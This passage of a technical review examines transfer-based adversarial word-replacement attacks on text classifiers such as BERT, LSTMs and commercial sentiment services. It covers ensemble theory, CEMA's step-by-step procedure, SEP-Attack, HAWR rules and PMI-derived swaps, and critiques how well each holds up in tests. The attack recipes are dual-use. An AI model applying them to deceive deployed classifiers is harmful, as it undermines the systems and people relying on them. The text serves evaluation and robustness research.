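1. Write it as [*L*ₚ(*x*\*) − *L*ₑ(*x*\*)] + [*L*ₑ(*x*\*) − *L*ₑ(*x*)] + [*L*ₑ(*x*) − *L*ₚ(*x*)].
2. The middle bracket can't be positive, because the attacker chose *x* to maximize *L*ₑ.
3. Each of the other brackets is at most *D*, the largest gap between *L*ₚ and *L*ₑ over all inputs.
4. The transferability error is therefore at most 2*D*.

The same reasoning explains why a classifier that fits its training examples also works on new ones. Here the source models correspond to the training examples, and the altered input corresponds to the classifier. An input that overfits to its source models fails on new models.

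The theory then splits the loss in two. Suppose the correct label is *y*, a model's output is *f*, and the loss is the squared difference (*f* − *y*)². If *f̄* is the average output over all models, then

transferability error = *L*ₚ(*x*\*) − (*f̄* − *y*)² − Var(*f*).

Yao and colleagues call (*f̄* − *y*)² the vulnerability term and Var(*f*), the variance of the models' outputs, the diversity term. The error is small when the average output is far from the correct label and when the models' outputs differ from one another. The second condition is less intuitive, and it depends on measuring success by loss instead of by wrong labels.

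In this invented example, the correct label is +1, and a model gives the wrong label if its output is below zero.

| Altered text | Outputs of three models | Vulnerability | Diversity | Average loss | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Q | −2.0, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 3.375 | 1 |

Under the theory, Q has the smaller transferability error because one model is badly wrong about it. But P fools all three models and Q fools only one, so an attacker would prefer P. The decomposition also concerns the outputs of all possible models for a given input, so it doesn't directly show which source models an attacker should pick.

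A further bound more directly supports the advice to use diverse source models. One of its terms measures the complexity of the models, and another grows with the statistical dependence between their parameters. Both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*. Yao and colleagues conclude that attackers should use more source models, make them more diverse, and use simpler ones when the attack is overfitting. They add that these aims can conflict, since a set of very simple models may not be very diverse.

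The bound indicates a direction but is too loose to give a useful estimate. Even if the source models are fully independent, the dependence term at 95% confidence exceeds the largest possible loss unless there are more than 90 models. With six models, it is almost four times the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing about an ensemble of the size that Yuan and colleagues recommend.

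Yao and colleagues experimented only on images. They trained 54 small networks, varying the architecture, the transformation of the training images and the strength of regularization, and used ensembles of them to attack ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network. As they increased the ensemble to 18 models, the attack success rate rose on all three datasets. But they added fully connected networks before convolutional ones, so the ensemble also became more similar to the target as it grew.

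The diversity term mattered little. During the attacks it was about ten times smaller than the loss. In the experiment with growing ensembles on CIFAR-10, it was about a hundred times smaller than the vulnerability term and sometimes fell while success rose. These experiments therefore support using many strong source models more than they support using diverse ones. Differences between source models may still help an attacker, but by raising the vulnerability of other models rather than by increasing the variance of their outputs.

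### Problems with testing ensemble attacks

Many ensemble attacks on images also send the target a few queries and use the answers to refine the attack. Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *TransferBench*, argue that earlier tests of these methods were biased because they neglected how the choice of source models affects transfer, left out targets trained to resist attack, and didn't check whether the queries were necessary.

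TransferBench has 17 settings on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some use source models with similar architectures, others mix architectures, and some have robust targets. The attacks being compared have the same query budget. Brau and colleagues found that existing methods did not generalize to the harder settings, and that refining an attack by querying the target brought little or no benefit over methods that never query it.

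In tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, plain averaging over four source models also outperformed five of seven later ensemble methods. Its average success rate was 66.8% across 13 models and defenses, including the four sources. The best method, which averages the loss over many models sampled around a trained one, reached 74.1%. One of the weakest, at 43.9%, makes its ensemble from random variants of a single network. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute the weakness of such methods largely to a lack of diversity.

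They also conclude that methods which adjust the members' weights or gradients outperform plain averaging, but in their own figures only one of the four methods they cite did better, by 0.3 points. The other three scored between 59.7% and 66.2%.

These results may not hold for word replacement, but the same questions apply. The 63-model study chose and tested its ensembles within one pool of models. Later text attacks often use source models closely related to the target, and some allow several attempts per text.

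### Later ensemble attacks on text

The simplest method is to run an existing attack until it fools several models at once. Kwon and Lee (2022) did this with TextFooler in *Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems*. On film reviews, their ensemble attack fooled an unknown target model 71.64% of the time. Texts made using a single source model fooled the target 19.01% of the time when the source was a CNN, 24.29% when it was an LSTM and 44.96% when it was BERT.

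Part of this gain may come from replacing more words, since an attack that must fool several models usually has to continue after it fools the easiest one. A single-model attack might also transfer better if it replaced more words. To separate this effect from that of using several models, a researcher would have to compare texts with the same number of replacements.

*Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble to choose between finished texts. Its method, CEMA, targets systems that perform several tasks, such as classifying and translating text.

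1. The attacker sends the system 100 texts and records its outputs for every task.
2. A pre-trained model turns each text and its outputs into one long vector, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into two groups.
3. The attacker trains a source model to predict a text's group, which reduces the several tasks to one two-way classification.
4. Three existing attacks each try to fool this source model. The attacker keeps the altered texts whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.8.
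5. The attacker retrains the source model several times, each time on a random 80% of the 100 texts, and selects the altered text that fools the most of these models. A tie goes to the text that most reduces the source model's confidence.

Two of these retrained models typically share about 64 of their 80 training texts, and all of them have the same architecture. They can therefore filter out accidents caused by a few training texts, but not weaknesses peculiar to that architecture or its tokenization. The attacks also change individual characters, so CEMA's results don't come from word replacement alone.

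In tests on pairs of sentiment and emotion classifiers, CEMA's success rate ranged from 59.6% to 80.8%. On one five-way sentiment task it was 73.6%, while the best of eight rival attacks, limited to 55 queries per text, reached 46.1%. The 100 texts used to train the source model came from the texts the attack was meant to alter, which helps the attack. With only 10 such texts, the success rate was still above 30%.

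Trying several attacks helps more when they fail on different texts. In one of the tests by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, two attacks each succeeded on 72.5% of texts, and both succeeded on 57.5%, so at least one succeeded on 87.5%. An attacker who always chose the right version would reach 87.5%, while one who chose at random would average 72.5%. The retrained models are meant to improve this choice. Going from one attack to three raised CEMA's average success rate considerably, but the ablation tests don't vary the number of retrained models, so they don't show how well those models select the right version.

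### SEP-Attack

*SEP-Attack* gives its four source models different weights, on the grounds that some will be better guides to the target than others. An attacker who can't query the target can't learn which, so the method tries several sets of weights that differ from one another as much as possible.

For each altered text, the attack takes each source model's probability for the true label and subtracts that model's highest probability for any other label. It weights these differences by model, adds them up and searches for the text with the lowest total. A text made with weights that favor ALBERT may therefore use different words from one made with weights that favor an LSTM.

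The method generates many random lists of weights and selects four with a determinantal point process, a random procedure that is more likely to pick sets of dissimilar items. The probability of picking a set is proportional to the determinant of a matrix that contains the products **w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ for every pair of lists in the set. For two lists, this determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram they span. With two source models, for example, the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a determinant of 1, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) have a determinant of 0.01, so the procedure is 100 times as likely to pick the first pair.

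The attacker uses each list to guide ten rounds of replacing words and restoring some of the originals. This yields up to 40 altered texts, and the attacker sends the ten most promising to the target. The table gives attack success rates with BERT as the target and ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN as the sources. "Ensemble TextFooler" is Kwon and Lee's method. The query attacks could query BERT up to 100 times per text.

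| Dataset | Ensemble TextFooler | Best of six query attacks | Weighted ensemble, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 19.1% | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| AG News | 12.7% | 40.5% | 58.8% |
| Yelp | 27.5% | 45.9% | 93.0% |
| IMDB | 37.4% | 45.4% | 99.1% |

The gap between 12.7% and 58.8% on AG News overstates the advantage of the weighted ensemble, because the 58.8% counts a success if any of ten texts fools BERT. The average success rate of a single text could be as low as 5.9%, if exactly one of the ten worked in each successful attack, or as high as 58.8%, if all ten always worked or failed together. If the texts succeeded independently and with equal probability, each would need only an 8.5% chance to produce the same result. *SEP-Attack* also allows rival ensemble methods ten attempts, but TextFooler normally produces one text per run, so it gains little from the other nine attempts.

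Ensemble TextFooler also did much worse in these later tests than in Kwon and Lee's own experiments, where it reached 71.64%. Its highest rate here was 53.0%, against a CNN on IMDB. Differences in the targets, source models, datasets and permitted number of changes could all contribute.

The diverse weights seem to contribute little. When the researchers replaced them with randomly sampled weights, success on AG News fell from 58.8% to 57.3%, or about seven texts. On Yelp, it fell from 93.0% to 89.7% if, as seems likely, the 99.1% printed beside the lower figure is a copying error. Neither comparison includes equal weights, so neither shows that varying the weights is better than plain averaging.

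Most of the method's strength must therefore come from elsewhere. Letting it temporarily exceed the perturbation budget adds more than eight points on AG News, and the ten attempts may add much more. Text length probably matters too, since a 15% budget allows far more replacements in an IMDB review than in a short news item.

BERT is hardly more resistant than older networks in these tests. On AG News, the attack succeeded against BERT 58.8% of the time, against the LSTM 63.2% and against the CNN 63.7%. On Yelp, it fooled BERT more often than the CNN. In the 63-model study, by contrast, BERT models were by far the hardest targets for texts made on older networks. But the sources used against BERT here include two closely related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa. When the LSTM or CNN is the target, three of the four sources are Transformers and none has the same architecture as the target. A test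 with only older networks as sources would show whether the attack overcomes BERT's resistance or just benefits from the similarity between BERT and its sources.

*SEP-Attack* does include some harder targets. Training BERT on adversarial texts from another attack, HotFlip, lowered the success rate on AG News from 58.8% to 33.3%, but the rate on IMDB was still 85.4%. The attack was also tested on two commercial sentiment services with 100 Yelp reviews, again with up to ten attempts per review. Its success rate was 64.1% on Alibaba's service and 75.3% on Google's, while the best rival attacks, with 100 queries, reached 59.8% and 37.1%. These services are a better test of an unknown target than the researchers' own classifiers, because no information about the services' designs was available to guide the choice of source models.

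## Word-replacement rules drawn from an ensemble

An ensemble attack starts a new search for every text. If some word swaps mislead many models in many texts, an attacker could find them once and apply them as rules to new texts without searching again. The change from "cut" to "contract" that fooled all 63 classifiers came from a list of such rules.

### Rules found on a single model

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for rules that reveal a model's faults without changing the meaning of the text. One rule replaces "movie" with "film". They found the rules in four steps.

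1. Paraphrase the texts that the model gets right, and keep the paraphrases that change its answer. To make paraphrases, the researchers trained models to translate English into Portuguese or French and back again.
2. Turn each successful paraphrase into several candidate rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" changes the answer, the candidates include "What" to "Which", "What color" to "Which color", and "What" to "Which" before any noun.
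3. Drop the rules that too often change the meaning. The bare rule "What" to "Which" fails here, because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"
4. Choose a small set of rules that together cause many errors with little overlap, and show them to a person, who rejects any that change the meaning after all.

The third step relies on a score. If P(*x*′ | *x*) is the probability that translating the text *x* out of English and back produces *x*′, the score of the paraphrase is

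S(*x*, *x*′) = min(1, P(*x*′ | *x*) / P(*x* | *x*)).

Dividing by the probability of getting the original back makes the scores of different texts comparable. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a paraphrase as equivalent if it scored above 0.0008, a cutoff they derived from crowd workers' judgments. They kept a rule if at least 90% of the paraphrases it produced passed. The human check in the fourth step matters because a paraphrase can be a thousand times less likely than the original and still count as equivalent.

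One of the models the researchers tested was a simple sentiment classifier, trained on MR, that scores single words and pairs of neighboring words. They tried their rules on sentences from IMDB reviews. Replacing "movie" with "film" turned 2% of the classifier's correct answers into errors, and replacing "film" with "movie" turned 1%. In the published examples, "film" makes negative reviews look positive and "movie" makes positive reviews look negative, as in the invented classifiers A and B. Changing "is" to "was" caused errors on 4% of the sentences.

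Finding such rules by hand is hard. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to each write at most ten rules for the sentiment classifier. These rules turned 3.3% of its correct answers into errors. The same people then reviewed 20 automatically found rules and accepted at most ten each. The accepted rules turned 10.9% of the correct answers into errors. Reviewing the rules took less than half as long as writing them.

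These results show that one swap can work across many texts, but not that it works across models, because the researchers found and tested each set of rules on the same model. They noticed that two different question-answering systems, one for written paragraphs and one for images, both failed when "Which" replaced "What". *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) tested rules collected from one model on other classifiers. Its rules replace adjectives before nouns, such as "good" with "fantastic", but one replaces "first" with "second", which changes the meaning.

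### The HAWR algorithm

Yuan and colleagues wanted rules that would fool almost any model, so they drew them from an ensemble. They call their method HAWR, for "highly-transferable adversarial word replacement". Each rule applies to texts with a particular label *z* and replaces a word *w* with a word *v*. Each rule also has a salience, a number used to rank it against the other rules.

The algorithm goes through every text in the training set and tries every allowed swap, one at a time. For each swap, it records how far the ensemble's logit for the true label falls and how far the logits for the other labels rise. The salience of a rule is the average of these totals over all the places where the rule applies:

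*h*(*z*, *w* → *v*) = average of { [*g*(*x*; *z*) − *g*(*x*′; *z*)] + Σ over *z*′ ≠ *z* of [*g*(*x*′; *z*′) − *g*(*x*; *z*′)] }.

Here *g*(*x*; *z*) is the ensemble's average logit for label *z*, *x* is a training text with that label, and *x*′ is the same text after the swap.

Suppose the word "clumsy" appears in two negative reviews in the training set, and the algorithm replaces it with "awkward". The logits in this example are invented.

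| Original review | Negative logit | Positive logit | Fall plus rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A clumsy remake" | 1.6 → 0.2 | −0.8 → 0.5 | 1.4 + 1.3 = 2.7 |
| "Clumsy, tedious and overlong" | 2.0 → 1.7 | −1.0 → −0.8 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |

The salience of the rule is (2.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.6. With two labels, the total for each text is the amount by which the true label's lead shrinks. The first review had a lead of 2.4, so the swap changes its label. The second had a lead of 3.0 and keeps most of it. The average doesn't describe either review very well because the rule ignores the rest of the text.

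With four labels, as in AG News, the total is a less exact guide to a swap's effect. A swap that raises the logits of all three wrong labels by 0.5 each scores the same as one that raises a single wrong label's logit by 1.5, although the second is more likely to change the prediction. A swap that raised all four logits by 1 would score −1 + 3 = 2 but leave the probabilities unchanged.

Besides averaging over models, HAWR averages over all the texts that contain the word, which removes some of the effects of particular sentences. But a word that occurs in only one training text gets its salience from that text alone, and the published algorithm sets no minimum number of occurrences. A large chance effect for a rare word can therefore outrank a smaller effect that holds across hundreds of texts.

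Deriving the rules takes a lot of computation. If each of the 120,000 training stories in AG News allowed 50 swaps, each model in an ensemble of six would have to process six million altered stories, for a total of 36 million runs. But the attacker does this only once and can then use the rules on any number of texts.

### How the rules alter a text

To alter a text, the attacker needs its correct label and the list of rules. The attacker applies the rule with the highest salience among those that fit the text, then repeats this for the remaining words until the perturbation budget runs out. This requires no queries to the target model and no further runs of the ensemble.

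Because the attacker never sees the target's answer, HAWR can't stop at the first error. With a budget of 30%, it can replace 12 words of a 40-word news story. PWWS stops as soon as the label changes. HAWR can therefore change more words than PWWS under the same budget, which may help it fool the target but also makes the text stranger.

Yuan and colleagues compared the attacks with a budget of 30%, using rules from a six-model ensemble chosen by their genetic algorithm. The table gives attack success rates.

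| Dataset and target | HAWR | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| AG News, LSTM | 75.9% | 64.1% | 80.7% |
| AG News, CNN | 75.1% | 76.1% | 88.7% |
| AG News, BERT | 33.0% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| MR, all 63 models | 87.7% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| MR, LSTM | 95.3% | 95.2% | 97.4% |
| MR, CNN | 89.1% | 93.5% | 96.6% |
| MR, BERT | 58.3% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

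Across all the models on AG News, HAWR did as well as PWWS, which needed about 176 queries per text. The genetic attack did clearly better than both but needed about 381. Yuan and colleagues call HAWR comparable to the two query attacks, which is fair for the older networks but overstates HAWR's results on BERT. The genetic attack fooled BERT twice as often as HAWR did on AG News, and even PWWS was 20 points ahead of HAWR on MR.

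HAWR's lead of almost 12 points over PWWS against the LSTM is surprising, since PWWS could measure each word's effect on the model it was attacking. One possible explanation is that PWWS ranks words by changes in probability, which can miss a swap's effect on a confident model, while HAWR uses logits. Another is that HAWR uses its whole budget on every text. The study doesn't test either explanation.

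The average over all 63 models apparently includes the six from which the rules came, since Yuan and colleagues don't mention leaving them out. Including them can't have made much difference, because even if the rules had fooled those six every time, the average for the other 57 on AG News would still be 65.7%. As in the tests of the ensembles themselves, it matters more that the genetic algorithm had picked the six to suit this pool.

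### Three unseen models

The strongest evidence that the rules generalize comes from SNLI, because Yuan and colleagues tested them there on models outside the pool. They first rebuilt their 63 models for natural language inference. Each model encoded the two sentences separately, joined the encodings and passed the result to a small network that chose the label. As before, the researchers then measured transfer between the models, chose six for an ensemble and drew rules from it.

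The three targets were not used in this. ESIM and the decomposable attention model compare the two sentences word by word, unlike the models in the pool, and XLNet is a large pre-trained Transformer. The table compares HAWR with TextFooler, again with a budget of 30%.

| Target | HAWR | TextFooler | Queries per text for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 72.4% | 72.9% | 24.8 |
| Decomposable attention | 73.8% | 75.8% | 23.7 |
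| XLNet | 68.4% | 67.7% | 24.4 |

The HAWR rules required no queries to the target and came within two points of TextFooler, which used about 24 per text. If each attack used its usual substitutes, the comparison somewhat favors HAWR, because TextFooler also checks sentence similarity.

The result for XLNet is more than double HAWR's 33.0% against BERT on AG News, so pre-training doesn't always protect a model from the rules. But because SNLI sentences are short, the word replacements may have changed the correct label of some texts counted as successes.

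The test used only three target models, all trained for the same task on the same public dataset as the ensemble. It shows that the rules transfer to new model designs, but not whether they would transfer to a model trained on different sentence pairs.

### Rules from word counts alone

If the weaknesses come from patterns in the training data, it should be possible to find some of the rules without any neural network. Yuan and colleagues tried this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often a word and a label occur together than chance would give. The usual definition is

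PMI(*w*, *z*) = log₂ [*p*(*w*, *z*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*z*))],

where *p*(*w*, *z*) is the probability of the word and the label together, and *p*(*w*) and *p*(*z*) are their separate probabilities. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and 30 of a word's 40 occurrences are in positive reviews. The ratio for the positive label is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, so the PMI is about 0.58. For the negative label the ratio is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 and the PMI is −1.

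To rank rules by word counts, the researchers kept the structure of HAWR's salience and put PMI in place of the logits:

*h*(*z*, *w* → *v*) = [PMI(*w*, *z*) − PMI(*v*, *z*)] + Σ over *z*′ ≠ *z* of [PMI(*v*, *z*′) − PMI(*w*, *z*′)].

A rule ranks highly if the old word is typical of the true label and the new word is typical of other labels.

On AG News, the PMI rules fooled the 63 models 39.6% of the time, compared with 69.0% for HAWR. On MR, the rates were 79.0% and 87.7%. Against BERT alone, the PMI rules succeeded 19.7% of the time on AG News and 45.1% on MR. These rules were derived from the data alone, without attacking a source model, so their successes can't come from one model's quirks. Tramèr and colleagues' experiment with average images, which also used only the data, led to the same conclusion for digits.

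The ratio between the two methods' success rates is nine-tenths on MR and somewhat more than half on AG News. These ratios may not equal the share of the weakness that word counts explain, because the two sets of rules may fool the models on different texts. Replacing 30% of a text's words would also cause some errors even if the attacker chose the swaps at random, and the study doesn't report how many. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words, BERT still classified most MR texts correctly, so random swaps probably account for some of the PMI rules' success but far from all of it.

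Yuan and colleagues believe that HAWR does better because logits reflect both the nature of neural networks and the contexts in which the swaps occur. Both explanations are plausible. A network with pre-trained vectors may treat a word that never occurs in the training reviews as positive because it resembles other positive words. In "not brilliant", the word "brilliant" affects the prediction differently than it does on its own.

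But part of the gap may come from PMI itself, which is a poor way to rank words. A word that occurs once, in a positive review, gets the same PMI as a word that occurs 50 times and only in positive reviews. A single occurrence is weak evidence, and a trained classifier will usually give the two words different weights. A better comparison would take the rules from a bag-of-words classifier, which also ignores context but learns to discount rare words. If its rules came close to HAWR's success rate, the gap would have little to do with neural networks or context. The 39.6% is therefore best read as a minimum for what simple word statistics could achieve on AG News.

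### What the rules look like

Yuan and colleagues list five rules from MR for each label, with the PMI of every word before and after the swap. The values are hard to interpret at first because the highest is 6.478, which is too high for a dataset with two equally common labels, like MR. For such a dataset, PMI can't exceed 2 under the study's formula, which has no logarithm, or 1 with a base-2 logarithm.

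The values therefore make sense only relative to one another, but they follow a pattern. "Bizarre" has the same value, 5.478, for both labels, and words that have a value for only one label have 6.478. The difference is exactly 1, as it would be with base-2 logarithms. The table is consistent with ordinary PMI plus a constant of 5.478, with zero for any word and label that never occur together. On this reading, we can use the values to estimate the share of each word's occurrences that are in positive reviews. The shares below are such estimates, and Yuan and colleagues don't give them.

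| Label of the text | Swap | Positive share, old word | Positive share, new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | flaws → flaw | 100% | 5% |
| Positive | average → mediocre | about 60% | 5% |
| Positive | glorious → splendiferous | 100% | no occurrences |
| Positive | web → network | 100% | 0% |
| Positive | brilliant → brainy | 81% | 0% |
| Negative | toilet → bathroom | 0% | 100% |
| Negative | excellent → splendid | 72% | 100% |
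| Negative | bizarre → outlandish | 50% | 100% |
| Negative | excruciating → harrowing | 0% | 86% |
| Negative | routine → everyday | 5% | 100% |

The positive and negative shares add up to 100% for every word with a value for both labels, except "average", where they add up to 96%. The row for "flaws" seems to contain a printing error, since its stated differences are correct only if 6.408 and 6.478 are swapped. The estimates use the swapped values.

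The most informative swap, from "flaws" to "flaw", changes only a plural to a singular, yet "flaws" seems to occur only in positive reviews and "flaw" almost only in negative ones. This is probably because critics write "for all its flaws" when they are about to recommend a film, and write about "a fatal flaw" when they aren't. The pattern helps a classifier on ordinary reviews, but it is fragile in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because an attacker can reverse it without changing what the review says about the film.

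Other swaps exploit accidents in the training data. Neither "web" nor "network" is inherently favorable or unfavorable, and each probably occurs only a few times in MR, which is a small dataset. A model trained on other reviews would have no reason to treat the two words as a model trained on MR does. "Splendiferous" doesn't seem to occur in the training data at all, so for a word-based model with no pre-trained vector for it, replacing "glorious" with "splendiferous" has the same effect as deleting "glorious".

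Yuan and colleagues conclude from the differences in PMI between synonyms that the training data is biased. That fits "flaws" and "flaw", but not every rule. "Mediocre" is harsher than "average", so a classifier is right to treat it as evidence of a negative review. A separate problem is that such pairs may not be synonyms at all. The researchers also selected the ten rules as examples, so these don't show how closely HAWR's ranking follows PMI across the whole list.

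The estimated constant may also help explain why the PMI rules did so much worse on AG News than on MR. Suppose the old word occurs only with the true label. On MR, replacing it with a word that occurs only with the wrong label scores 13.0, and replacing it with a neutral word scores 6.5, so the misleading word correctly ranks higher. With four equally common labels and the same constant, a word that occurs with only one wrong label scores 15.0, but a neutral word that occurs equally with all four scores 18.4, because it gains from the constant three times, once for each wrong label. If the researchers used the same scale on AG News, their PMI rules would often have chosen neutral words over misleading ones.

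### The 2026 retest

HAWR does less well in *SEP-Attack*, which uses it as one of its baselines. The table gives HAWR's attack success rates.

| Dataset | BERT | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 22.4% | 23.5% | 22.2% |
| MR | 38.0% | 49.5% | 45.6% |
| Yelp | 42.7% | 52.8% | 52.7% |
| IMDB | 25.9% | 65.7% | 57.7% |

The perturbation budget was 15% instead of 30%, which allows six replacements in a 40-word story instead of 12. The smaller budget alone should lower the success rates considerably, but it doesn't obviously explain why, on AG News, the rate against BERT fell by only a third from the 2021 figure while the rates against the LSTM and the CNN fell by more than two-thirds.

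The choice of source models may explain some of the difference. In 2021, the rules came from six models selected for how well their adversarial texts transferred, and five of the six were LSTMs, BiLSTMs or CNNs. In the retest, the rules came from four models not selected this way, and at least two were always Transformers. The new rules would therefore have suited BERT better than the old ones did, and LSTMs and CNNs worse. Running the six-model ensemble at both budgets would separate the effect of the source models from the effect of the budget.

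*SEP-Attack* instead attributes HAWR's low success rates to its rules ignoring the differences between texts. The two reviews with "clumsy" show this limitation. A HAWR rule as Yuan and colleagues define it doesn't even specify a part of speech, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues could restrict a rule to certain neighboring words. But the same limitation applied in 2021, so it can't account for the fall in success rates since then. HAWR was also a competitor to the method *SEP-Attack* proposes, so the researchers had little reason to look for the settings that suited HAWR best.

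HAWR still did better than Kwon and Lee's ensemble version of TextFooler in every combination of dataset and target except BERT on IMDB, 11 of the 12. It was much weaker against a BERT model trained on adversarial texts from HotFlip, fooling that model on 11.6% of AG News stories. It succeeded 9.8% of the time against Alibaba's commercial sentiment service and 18.6% of the time against Google's.

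## Whether the replacements keep the meaning

Transfer rates and attack success rates count an answer as an error when it differs from the original label, so they are accurate only if that label still fits the altered text. If a word replacement turns a favorable review into an unfavorable one, a classifier that switches from positive to negative is right. If many classifiers made the same switch, that would not show a shared weakness. Yuan and colleagues call their word-replacement rules semantics-preserving, but they don't report having human readers check this.

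### Published swaps

The effect of their rule that replaces "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews depends on the sentence. In an invented review, "more fun than the average sequel" would become "more fun than the mediocre sequel", which is still praise. But a snippet labeled positive in MR may be no warmer than "an average thriller, neatly made", and most readers would probably call that negative if "mediocre" replaced "average".

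Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" is less likely to change the text's correct label. A "brainy performance" is an odd phrase, but few readers would take it as criticism.

Two of the news examples that fooled all 63 classifiers are also questionable. In one, "Nortel Networks" became "Nortel Web" and its "executives" became "administrators". The company now has the wrong name, but the story still reports that a troubled firm is cutting 3,500 jobs, so its topic hasn't changed. In the other, "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush" in a story about a deal in Congress to extend tax cuts. The effect on the label is less clear here because AG News has no category for domestic politics. Readers might already have hesitated between World and Business, and "President" was one of their clues.

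A swap can change the correct label, damage the text but leave its label clear, or keep the meaning. A classifier should change its prediction only in the first case. The table gives an example of each from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020). All three swaps changed BERT's prediction on a film review from negative to positive.

| Effect of the swap | Original | Altered |
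|---|---|---|
| Changes the correct label | "always watchable yet hardly memorable" | "always watchable yet just memorable" |
| Damages the text, label still clear | "some clever bits", in a film "only partly satisfying" | "some clever smithereens", in a film "only partly satisfying" |
| Keeps the meaning | "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" | "Skip the films and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" |

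Sometimes the original label is the problem. Another of their examples describes missteps that send "a fascinating, riveting story" "down the path of the mundane". BERT classified it as positive with 99.1% confidence, and its label in the dataset is presumably positive too, since attacks normally start from correct predictions. After two swaps, BERT classified it as negative. That counts as an error, although many readers would have called the original negative.

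Recent attacks produce the same mixture. In the examples in *SEP-Attack* (2026), "good" performances become "adequate" ones, which could well change a reader's verdict, and "great" noodle soup becomes "whopping". In a story about unskilled jobs, an employers' "organisation" becomes "organisms", and BERT's label changes from Business to Sci/Tech. The new word suggests biology, but the story is still about employment. *SEP-Attack* reports no human check, and neither do Yuan and colleagues.

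### Synonyms in the wrong sense

Many of the odd swaps occur because a word has several senses. "Chairman" can replace "president" when the text is about the head of a company, but not when it is about the head of state of the United States. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools the lists without checking which sense the text uses.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) measured how often the replacements match the sense of the original word. They took 4,140 adversarial texts that PWWS had made against a BERT classifier on AG News, and used software to identify the sense of each original word. Of the 26,600 swaps, only 20.2% used a synonym for that sense, while 75.4% used a synonym for a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would match the sense of "recommend", but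 "urge" would not. Another 3.8% of the swaps only changed the word's form, such as from a verb to a noun.

The 75.4% figure measures mismatched senses, not changed meanings or labels. WordNet divides senses finely, so a synonym for a neighboring sense may preserve the meaning, and some of the mismatches will be software errors. Even a synonym with the right sense can change the label. "Average" and "mediocre" can both describe something unexceptional, but replacing the first with the second can make a lukewarm review negative. The mismatch rate is still relevant to the 63-model study, which took its substitutes from WordNet and checked only their part of speech.

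Attacks that use word vectors or a language model offer even fewer dictionary synonyms. Chiang and Lee checked the 30 nearest neighbors, in counter-fitted vectors, of words that TextFooler had replaced. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense the text used, and 1.01 were synonyms in another sense. When BERT filled in the masked word, the figures were 0.08 and 0.36. Most of the other candidates had no link to the original word in WordNet, though no human judges rated them.

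### What human readers said

The researchers who proposed these attacks usually did ask people about the results. Alzantot and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both report that human judges still gave the altered texts the correct label. But the panels were small: 20 people for Alzantot and colleagues' attack, six for PWWS and two for TextFooler, according to a count by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*

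Morris and colleagues ran a larger check on TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. For each combination of attack and dataset, they sampled 100 altered film or business reviews that had fooled the classifier and collected ten judgments on each. Judges saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree").

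Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two long passages "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. Studies that ask people whether passages are similar, rather than whether they mean the same thing, will therefore make an attack look better at keeping the meaning.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rate single word swaps from four attacks on BERT. For each attack, workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 swaps within an 11-word window of text. They rated how far they agreed that the swap preserves the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree". PWWS's average fell from 3.83 for isolated pairs to 2.70 in context, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that its synonyms often match the wrong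 sense of the original word. TextFooler's average fell less, from 3.88 to 3.47.

Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole texts were valid, by which they meant that every swap in the text scored at least 5. If a share *q* of an attack's swaps pass and *p*(*i*) is the share of its texts with *i* swaps, the estimate is

*p*(1) *q* + *p*(2) *q*² + *p*(3) *q*³ + …

With *q* = 0.24, for example, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two swaps has a 5.8% chance, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. By this estimate, about 4% of TextFooler's texts and 1% of BAE's were valid, and the figures for PWWS and BERT-Attack were in between.

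The formula assumes that good and bad swaps are distributed at random across texts. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, because swaps that a reader would accept individually are harder to accept together. But good swaps may cluster, since some texts contain many words with close synonyms. If 24% of the two-swap texts had only good swaps and the rest had only bad ones, *q* would still be 0.24, but 24% of those texts would be valid instead of the 5.8% the formula gives.

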